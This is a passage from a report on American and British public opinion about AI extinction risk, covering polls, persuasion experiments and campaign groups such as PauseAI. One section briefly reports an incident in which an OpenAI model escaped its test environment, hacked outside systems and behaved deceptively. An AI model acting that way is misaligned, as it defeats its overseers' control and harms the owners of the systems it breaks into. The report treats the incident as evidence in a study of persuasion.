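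The 2023 statement on extinction used a third kind of wording, calling for reducing the risk to be a global priority. People can support that without thinking extinction likely or even being especially worried. AP-NORC's question about keeping AI under human control is similar, though it concerns the American government and doesn't mention extinction. The eight in ten who considered this highly important may have been thinking of chatbots, weapons or their jobs. Few people object to making safety a priority when they aren't asked what should rank below it.

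The three figures are useful for different purposes. A politician who promises to keep AI under human control can expect very little opposition to that promise. Quinnipiac's 73% suggests that most people would at least listen to a warning about survival without finding it absurd. Jain's 27% is a better guide to how many people accept the strong claim that campaigners make, and it is still a remarkable share of voters to accept a prediction of human extinction.

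A more basic objection to such polls is that many people have never thought about AI and extinction until a pollster asks, so they may make up an answer on the spot and forget it afterwards. No pollster has published a direct test of this for extinction, but there is some evidence on opinions about AI more generally. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,241 people the same questions twice, about four months apart. Their two answers on whether AI would be good or bad for the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second. This suggests that people weren't answering at random, though many did shift. Answers about extinction may well be less stable, because it is further from everyday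 experience.

Ignorance can't fully explain the worry. In a late 2024 YouGov survey that MarketingProfs describes, 36% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, but if the fear came only from never having thought about AI, this group should have been less worried than the rest.

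### Three years of repeated questions

Comparable data on public opinion about AI over long periods is rare because most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time, according to Our World in Data. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth".

In April 2023, between the pause letter and the statement on extinction, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI could cause human extinction. It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The total fell to about 43% in a survey of 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023), and to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. The last survey had only 1,110 respondents, so its margin of error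 is about three percentage points, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a ten-point fall.

Later in 2025, YouGov found that concern had risen again since March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern grew from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. Unless concern fell substantially among moderates, more Americans now worry about AI ending humanity than in 2023.

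Pew Research Center has a longer series of polls on a different subject, the growing use of AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about it in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure rose to 52% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

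YouGov's measure of extinction fears was much lower by the end of 2024, while Pew's measure of everyday unease about AI hardly changed. Warnings also seem to have been scarcer in the news by then. Fear of extinction may depend more on news coverage than everyday unease does, because people encounter AI at work and on their phones regardless of the news, but most hear about extinction only when someone warns of it. This reading is tentative because both series are short, and news coverage and public concern may both have been responding to the same events.

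Neither series closely follows Downs's cycle. The unease that appeared in 2023 has lasted three years, longer than a passing alarm would, but it stopped growing while AI became much more capable.

### Whether September 2026 changed minds

Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after 8 September, which helps show whether the September warnings changed opinion. The question was whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In late September, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. The pollsters describe this as little changed from March, so the most widely read AI warning yet had no visible effect on this measure.

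It is a poor test, though, because someone who finds a chatbot useful every day can answer "more good" and still be frightened by what Coxon and Hubinger wrote. Quinnipiac's 73% would be a much better test if an earlier poll had asked the question in the same words. Without that earlier figure, nobody can tell whether concern about survival was just as high in August.

In June, 27% of Jain's respondents judged extinction from AI likely, and in September a majority in Politico's poll said AI could destroy humanity. The two results don't show that fear rose, because far more people will accept that something could happen than that it probably will. Pew's latest figures are from June, so they don't show whether fear rose by September either.

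The Annenberg surveys, which ran in February and March and again in June and July, show that people turned against having data centres nearby but did not become more pessimistic about AI. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, but both changes were small enough to be chance.

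Opinion on data centres had already shifted considerably before Coxon resigned, so any estimate of how much the September warnings turned Americans against AI has to account for that earlier shift.

### Jobs, privacy and other worries

When pollsters ask about particular harms, people show the most concern about those closest to their own lives. Annenberg asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Extinction was not one of them. Respondents most often expected a negative effect on personal privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Annenberg asked about some areas in winter and others in summer, so small differences between them mean little.

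Medical research was the only area in which more people expected AI to have a positive effect than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. CBS News also found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI. This may partly explain why so many want to slow AI and so few want to stop it. A campaign for safety standards can promise both safety and the medical treatments people expect from AI, while a campaign for a complete halt has to persuade them to wait longer for those treatments.

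Worry about jobs has grown fast. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew Research Center found 71% expecting fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. But people are much less worried about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before.

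Most Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they tend to think this will happen to other people. Extinction would happen to everyone, but it may feel even more remote. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune, said his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." People who feel that way are unlikely to join a movement, if Klandermans is right that people get angry more readily when they believe they can change things.

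When Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 possible concerns over AI, the suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin.

### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is harder to measure than concern because the answer depends heavily on how many issues a respondent may choose. Jain's poll asked voters for their top two issues. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults in October which issues were most important to their vote and let them give as many as they liked. Gallup asked registered voters to rate issues one at a time, including the construction of data centres. Exit polls in November, described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), asked about data centres as a factor in people's votes. Estimates from these polls and Gallup's question on the country's biggest problem range from 1% to more than half.

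| What people had to do | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's biggest problem unprompted | Gallup, autumn 2026 | 1% named the advance of computers and technology |
| Give their two top issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% gave AI |
| Rate the importance of data-centre construction to their vote | Gallup, October 2026, in EconoTimes | 30% said extremely important |
| Say which issues were among the most important to their vote | AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | 35% included AI |
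| Say how far data centres affected their vote | CBS News exit polls, November 2026 | Over half called them a major factor |

More people choose AI when a poll lets them name more issues. The AP-NORC poll let voters call any number of issues important, and 85% included the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Questions that force people to choose between issues are a better guide to what politicians will act on. Apart from AP-NORC's, the two largest figures for AI-related issues also concern data centres, which people oppose for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

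In Jain's results, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. About 2% therefore both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. Among all other voters, about one in eighteen named AI as a top issue. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to rank it first or second.

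One explanation is that many of the 27% don't believe it the way they believe groceries cost more. Another is that they do believe it but expect it decades from now, or see no candidate who would prevent it. The title of Jain's piece says these voters "don't care", but the result doesn't show that, since a person can care about AI and still find two other problems more urgent.

Jain expects the low ranking to change if the danger becomes concrete. He compares this to Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States. Polls had shown that overturning the ruling would be unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Some of Jain's AI results fit this view. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two where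 workers already had the most exposure to AI.

Still, the comparison is limited, because overturning Roe took away a right that people already had, and large organisations on both sides had spent decades preparing for it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI more salient. A big enough crisis would be the disaster that campaigners against extinction are trying to prevent, so they have to hope that smaller accidents or job losses will be enough to make the public focus on AI.

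### The November 2026 midterms

Congressional staff correctly predicted in April that living costs would matter far more than AI in the midterms. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). That left only about three in ten for all other issues combined. NBC's exit polls also found that voters were most concerned with economics (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026).

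Registered voters told Gallup in October that the economy, health care and the Iran war mattered most to their vote for Congress (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

Data centres were the only part of the AI debate that featured visibly in the election. A month before the vote, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of registered voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them for it. Large majorities of November voters opposed having a data centre in their community. CBS News reports that most of these opponents voted for Democrats and says their opposition helped Democratic candidates.

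Data centres may have changed some people's votes, but the exit polls can't show that they did. Democrats had the advantage on almost every issue in NBC's exit polls, so many opponents of data centres would have voted for them anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so party loyalty or other issues usually mattered more to them.

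EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, as saying that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Residents can see a data centre, work out how it might affect their electricity bills and complain to a council that can refuse it. They have no comparable way to oppose superintelligence, which has no physical location and was not on any American ballot in November.

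### The same gap on climate change

Majorities of Americans have told pollsters for years that they worry about climate change, but few name it as the country's most important problem. They have more immediate concerns, such as paying the rent, and the worst harm from climate change seems far away or likely to fall on someone else. Climate change nevertheless produced one of the largest protest movements of the century, so a mass movement on AI could still form even if few people consider AI a top problem.

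A movement needs a minority who care a great deal, and national polls are not designed to find them. The closest group in Jain's poll is the 2% or so of voters who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue. That is about 60 of 3,008 people, too few to describe with confidence. Two per cent of American voters would be several million people, although the Dutch missile protests suggest that only a fraction of them would march.

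## What experiments show about raising or lowering concern

Polls measure how many people are worried at a given moment. Campaigners also need to know what makes people more or less worried, how long the change lasts and whether it leads anyone to act. To find out, researchers have to show people a message and measure what changes.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public book event at Harvard University with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. He argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered beforehand from colleagues, and the audience asked questions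 for another 13. Attendees could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

They matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. About half of these people worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates. Only one had heard nothing about the argument before that day, and 15 had heard a little. The respondents were also alarmed before Soares began. On average, they put the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% if companies carried on largely unimpeded. That was about three times the average that AI researchers gave in 2023 on a similar question without the assumption about companies.

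After the event, the average estimate was 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people were choosing among seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. People also became surer of their estimates, including some whose estimates had not changed.

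The people who knew least beforehand changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the argument, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow up the objections, such as the idea that language models trained on human writing might be easier to align. But only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to need an explanation. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of argument could have changed how much people thought they had known.

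Everyone in the room had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so the results are weak evidence about people who would have stayed at home. Without a control group, Kestin and Soares can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same questions twice or sensing which answers were expected. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the average change among everyone who came was smaller than the measured change. Soares was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. The pattern among newcomers is still encouraging for campaigners, though there were few newcomers.

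### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics think warnings like Soares's do damage even when they persuade people, because they draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs such risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

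For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about AI catastrophe, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

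The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The shift was modest, though people read only five headlines. Worry about immediate harms mostly did not fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear when they repeated the test on 4,800 new people. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

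This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction must reduce their concern about bias or lost jobs. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

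The caution is justified, because many critics worry about editors, legislators and funders, who do have limited pages, hours and money. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show how a parliamentary committee spends its year. Existential risk was so rare among the news articles Allaham and colleagues counted that it can hardly have pushed out coverage of other harms. Nobody has made a similar count for legislatures or research funders.

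### What a few pages of argument can do

A longer text might change opinions more than a headline does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change, were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Opinions almost certainly changed, but Bayes factors don't measure by how much.

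The result was inconclusive on the question closest to extinction, which was whether humans might lose control of AI. The researchers asked different questions about this before and after the reading, which makes a real change harder to detect, and they had no comparable group that read nothing.

The packet was a side test in a larger experiment. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, and some of these texts described AI in human terms, saying that systems "think" and "make decisions". That wording made little or no difference to their views. Hou and colleagues found that, in a single sitting, the content of the texts mattered much more than human-like language, which critics often blame for hype and misplaced fear.

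A single short argument has a smaller effect. In an informal poll reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, showed each respondent one of eleven texts and asked before and after how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity. The average answer beforehand was 24%, and the arguments raised it by about 1.3 percentage points. One in five respondents raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest kept it the same.

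One of the eleven texts was a dummy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. Some of them can't have been reading very closely, which is a reason to distrust small differences in any paid online survey, including more formal ones.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 then lowered their risk estimates and only seven raised them. The audience at Harvard also heard objections, but their estimates went up, most likely because Soares was there to answer. A campaigner with an hour and a willing audience can probably bring up the other side's case without reducing concern, but one with a leaflet may reduce it by doing so.

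AI experts' concern is harder to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 111 AI experts were randomly assigned to read either one of three well-known warnings about technology or a magazine article that did not discuss extinction. The warnings raised concern slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the experts had presumably seen the arguments before.

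### Extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners who can get only a minute of someone's time might do better to talk about something other than existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came first and messages about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

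Respondents have to choose between messages, so they can't call everything important. But the method only ranks the messages against each other. An extinction message could persuade many people and still come last if the others persuaded more. Trippenbach and colleagues also present the test as showing what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents were judging how compelling some sentences were. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

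Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about everyday harms to push AI up the political agenda and so create demand for rules that also reduce the catastrophic risks. That might happen, but legislators could equally respond to worried parents with a law on children's chatbots, which would do nothing to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some support for a broader approach. In July and August 2026 the firm played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Participants backed six policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script that worked best started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to a recent incident, and only then raised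 the possibility of AI threatening humanity. So a campaign for particular laws may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction, though a movement against extinction does.

Warnings about extinction may work poorly partly because of how people think about it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare a world without catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed most people, and one that killed everyone. Respondents thought extinction terrible and wanted it prevented, but most saw a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. Philosophers who worry about extinction often consider the second difference by far the larger, because only extinction rules out all future generations. Respondents seemed to be thinking about the deaths and suffering and much less about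 the lost future.

More people judged extinction uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long term, and even more did when the lost future would have been very good. These experiments were not about AI, but they suggest that a warning about AI killing the listener's own children will worry more people than one about trillions of unborn descendants. Recent campaigns have mostly used the first kind of warning.

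Campaigners could also try to make the danger feel closer. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers used AI to help people write a story in which cuts to American science funding left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist. Another group read about a girl cured of cancer, and a third wrote a story with no political content. Across the experiments, personalised stories made distant policy risks feel closer but changed attitudes less consistently. Nobody has published a similar test on AI catastrophe, and it is harder to see how one would work, since people have no personal experience of extinction to draw on.

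### Executives, scientists and incidents

Many of the best-known warnings have relied on the authority of the people who gave them. Engagious tried this appeal in its July sessions, telling its groups that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. It became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives in the script with the incident and reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on conservatives as well as liberals. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

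This is the best evidence so far that a concrete event works better than an appeal to authority, but it isn't strong. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part and didn't assign them to scripts at random. Between rounds, it also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Either of these changes could have helped.

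In the AI Impacts poll, the argument that experts take extinction seriously did worse than every other text, including one about music. One reason may be that it described experts as giving extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", while respondents' initial estimates averaged 24%. Someone who trusted the experts ought to have become less worried. The ranking is very rough, though, because there were fewer than 50 people per argument on average. Scientists should presumably be more persuasive than executives, but nobody seems to have tested this by showing randomly chosen people the same warning under a scientist's name, an executive's or a departing employee's.

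The only recent experiment comparing video with text comes from another field. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video about foreign policy with a short text, a long text and a long text with pictures. The researchers expected the video to have the strongest effect, but it did not. This suggests that video is not more persuasive in itself. However, the result may not apply to a skilfully made documentary, and far more people might watch a film than read a long article.

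### Fear and what to do about it

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether frightening people gets them to act. In Kim Witte's influential 1992 account, people who feel threatened look for a way to deal with the danger and act on it if they find one. Otherwise they manage their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Climate campaigners have taken this to mean that people disengage when they are warned of disaster but offered no remedy.

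*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, mostly in studies about health. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the effect was larger when the message told people what they could do. The paper found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. Fear worked better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for habits they have to keep up, so it may be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them involved in a movement.

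In the one direct test on AI, an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about existential risk raised people's sense of danger most, but a hopeful one produced the most support for regulation, apparently because it also persuaded them that regulation could work. Support for a six-month pause responded most clearly to fear. Both messages made people more likely to say they would look for more information and talk about the subject, so fear of AI didn't make them disengage, at least in their stated intentions.

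Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages face deeper obstacles. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three ideas come from general psychology, and none has been tested directly on AI warnings. The first also has weaker support than they acknowledge. In the replication project Many Labs 4, psychologists at 21 laboratories tried to reproduce the classic finding that reminding people of death makes them defend their worldview, and did not find the effect. The third fits better with what Engagious saw, since participants found warnings they had dismissed as implausible more believable once there was a real incident to point to.

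There is some evidence that people dismiss warnings about AI because they don't believe them, and some that they distrust the speaker. Conservatives who weren't moved by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei took the same danger seriously when the script described an event. No one used random assignment in either case.

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly assigned some of 1,041 working-age British adults to use generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and felt no more at risk from it, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. The experiment was about threats to jobs, so it does not show whether everyday use also reduces fear of extinction. If it does, that would be a serious problem for campaigners, because more than a billion people now use AI.

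Fatigue is the least tested of these explanations. Downs would have expected a tenth warning to have less effect than the first, but every AI experiment described here exposed people to a message only once or for one session. To study fatigue, researchers would have to send the same people repeated warnings over several months.

These experiments can't show how long the effects last, because Kestin and Soares, Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues all measured opinions only straight after the message. Lasting change is possible in principle. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a conversation with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. But that chatbot answered each person's own reasons, and five headlines are unlikely to affect anyone for as long.

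### From opinion to action

Only a few researchers have checked what people do after reading a message. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They showed some of them an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and jobs from a fictional politician, then offered everyone a choice of Change.org petitions.

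Almost 43% of the survey's respondents said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. More than nine in ten of those who said they would sign did not, compared with about three in ten in the Dutch petition campaign that Klandermans studied. The survey's respondents had to follow a link to another website and sign publicly, with no neighbour or activist to remind them. Other polls that ask people whether they would take action on AI may also overstate how many will.

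The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people who read an optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign any petition, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political argument reduces mobilisation overall. A campaigner could conclude more narrowly that hearing about AI's benefits as well as its harms seems to make people less willing to act, and that a public debate about AI will always include both.

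The clearest evidence that opinions and actions can change independently comes from research on issues other than AI risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 14,779 participants in total. Chatbots talked to British adults about real petitions, including one from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament on the risk of nuclear war and one on banks and climate change. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic such as recycling. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, which are very large effects for about seven minutes of conversation.

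The approaches that changed the most minds differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping them plan when and how they would act added 21.2, and letting the chatbot combine every technique added 23.7. With only 15 and eight conditions to compare, Hackenburg and colleagues could have missed a moderate link between opinion and action. But they also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among existing supporters. This experimental result closely matches Klandermans's distinction between persuading people and mobilising them.

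Climate researchers have found the same divide. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy by 2.6%. Stirring up negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. No intervention increased the work people did on a tedious task that led the researchers to have trees planted, and several reduced it. Gloomy messages may lead people to share information without leading them to make an effort.

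### What it costs to reach people

Participants in all of these experiments were paid to pay attention or, at Harvard, came because they were interested. A campaign has to find its own audience, which is expensive. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports research that put the cost of persuading a voter at about $100 by traditional campaign methods and $48 to $75 by chatbot, although the traditional methods were easier to expand. If persuading people about AI risk cost the same, persuading one per cent of Americans by traditional methods would cost more than $300 million. The comparison is crude because the figures come from electoral politics, where most people have already made up their minds and opponents are also spending money.

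Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all matters more than choosing the right technique. A campaign that can't count on free publicity could save money by looking for people who are already convinced instead of trying to convert the indifferent. Going by Jain's poll, tens of millions of American voters are already convinced, and most have probably never been asked to do anything about AI.

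## The campaign groups and what they ask for

The groups that could ask worried people to act are small, and most are less than four years old. The older ones, led by PauseAI, want governments to stop companies from developing AI that people might be unable to control. Several newer groups, whose leaders include climate organisers, campaign on that danger as well as lost jobs, electricity bills and children's safety. The main strategic dispute among people who want to slow AI down is whether one movement can combine all these causes.

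### PauseAI and its branches

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on the chat platform Discord, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. PauseAI now has more than 15 national groups. Meindertsma sits on the board, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years, then campaigned full-time without pay for two years.

PauseAI has one public demand, a pause in developing the most advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause a means to an end and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They keep to a single demand because they think a movement can't rally behind a list of carefully qualified policies. When Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, objected that a pause would leave the technology to other nations, the group replied in *UK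 Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it was not asking Britain to stop alone. The group would also exempt AI for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

Da Rui and Fournes think a treaty needs visible public support, agreement among elites, willing governments in several major powers, a workable text, and a movement ready to make use of a shocking event. PauseAI leaves others to draft the text and do most of the work of building agreement among elites. It is weakest in Asia, where it has contacts but no organised group. A treaty without China would leave one of the main competitors free to keep developing AI.

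Most of PauseAI's work is ordinary lobbying. An online tool lets supporters send a politician a personalised email in under a minute, and twelve national groups used a summit in India as an occasion to send thousands of emails in 14 countries. The German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and the French one has over a hundred paying members. About 200 people apply to volunteer every month. All these figures come from a fundraising appeal, and they don't show whether the lobbying has changed any votes.

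Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She put her astrophysics studies on hold to try to prevent it, and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Few people are that committed, to judge by the British branch. Joseph Miller, who runs it while studying for a doctorate in AI safety at Oxford, described its first year of serious organising in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). About 20 volunteers did more than three hours of work a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people turned up fairly reliably when asked. More than 60 politicians signed the branch's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments, and one MP has tabled its proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. But when a reader asked how many politicians had come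 to its film screening in Parliament, Miller recalled two MPs and one member of the House of Lords.

Miller sees two ways PauseAI UK could gain real influence. It could become a special interest group with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 15 for each MP, who would press politicians as persistently as the American sugar lobby does. Or an AI disaster short of extinction could bring a million people to a march that PauseAI UK was ready to organise. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers before AI transforms society at about 20% with current staff and funding, and about 50% with ten staff. Even 20% is optimistic, because the group would have to grow roughly a hundredfold.

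PauseAI US is a separate organisation with three employees, led by Holly Elmore. It sends volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. Elmore also publicly condemns people who work for AI companies, and some who share her fears object to how personal her criticism gets. Her colleagues reply that people who join AI companies hear mostly praise and ought to hear that the work is wrong. One reader, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, argued that no disclaimer would stop the public from judging the two organisations together while they share a name.

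### ControlAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race

ControlAI concentrates on lawmakers. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its "Direct Institutional Plan", thinks most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he argues that other policy groups act as if their problem were persuasion, and so worry too much about looking respectable. ControlAI instead tells politicians openly about the danger.

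PauseAI's leaders think the main obstacle is instead a lack of public support, which held back the politician who agreed with them in Brussels. Alfour could be right about most politicians, and PauseAI about those already briefed. If so, the two groups need each other, because ControlAI would make the case to politicians and PauseAI would bring voters' support.

Stop AI is more confrontational than PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI wants to prevent anyone from building AI with general, human-level abilities, and its members have blocked entrances to OpenAI's offices. In autumn 2026, Stop the AI Race, another group opposed to competition between AI companies, joined a wider campaign for a freeze.

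### Climate organisers arrive

Many PauseAI volunteers had never campaigned for anything before. Miller considers this an advantage, because it makes the group more appealing to people who dislike politics. But it also means the volunteers have had to learn organising as they go, while the climate movement has thousands of experienced organisers. Since late 2025, some of the climate movement's best-known organisers have moved into campaigning on AI.

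In Britain, Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry. They want the government to set up citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make legally binding decisions about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that climate and economic campaigners have often asked for such assemblies but have rarely had much success. Pull the Plug's *About Us* says the group is not against AI and promises that it will hold its own assembly if ministers refuse.

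Lurken thinks campaigners can talk about present harms and extinction without presenting them as rival concerns. In practice, Pull The Plug emphasises present harms. Its advertising for a march in London on 5 December 2026 listed data centres, surveillance, misinformation and the theft of copyrighted work, but not extinction. A citizens' assembly might vote for a pause or, just as easily, for payments to artists.

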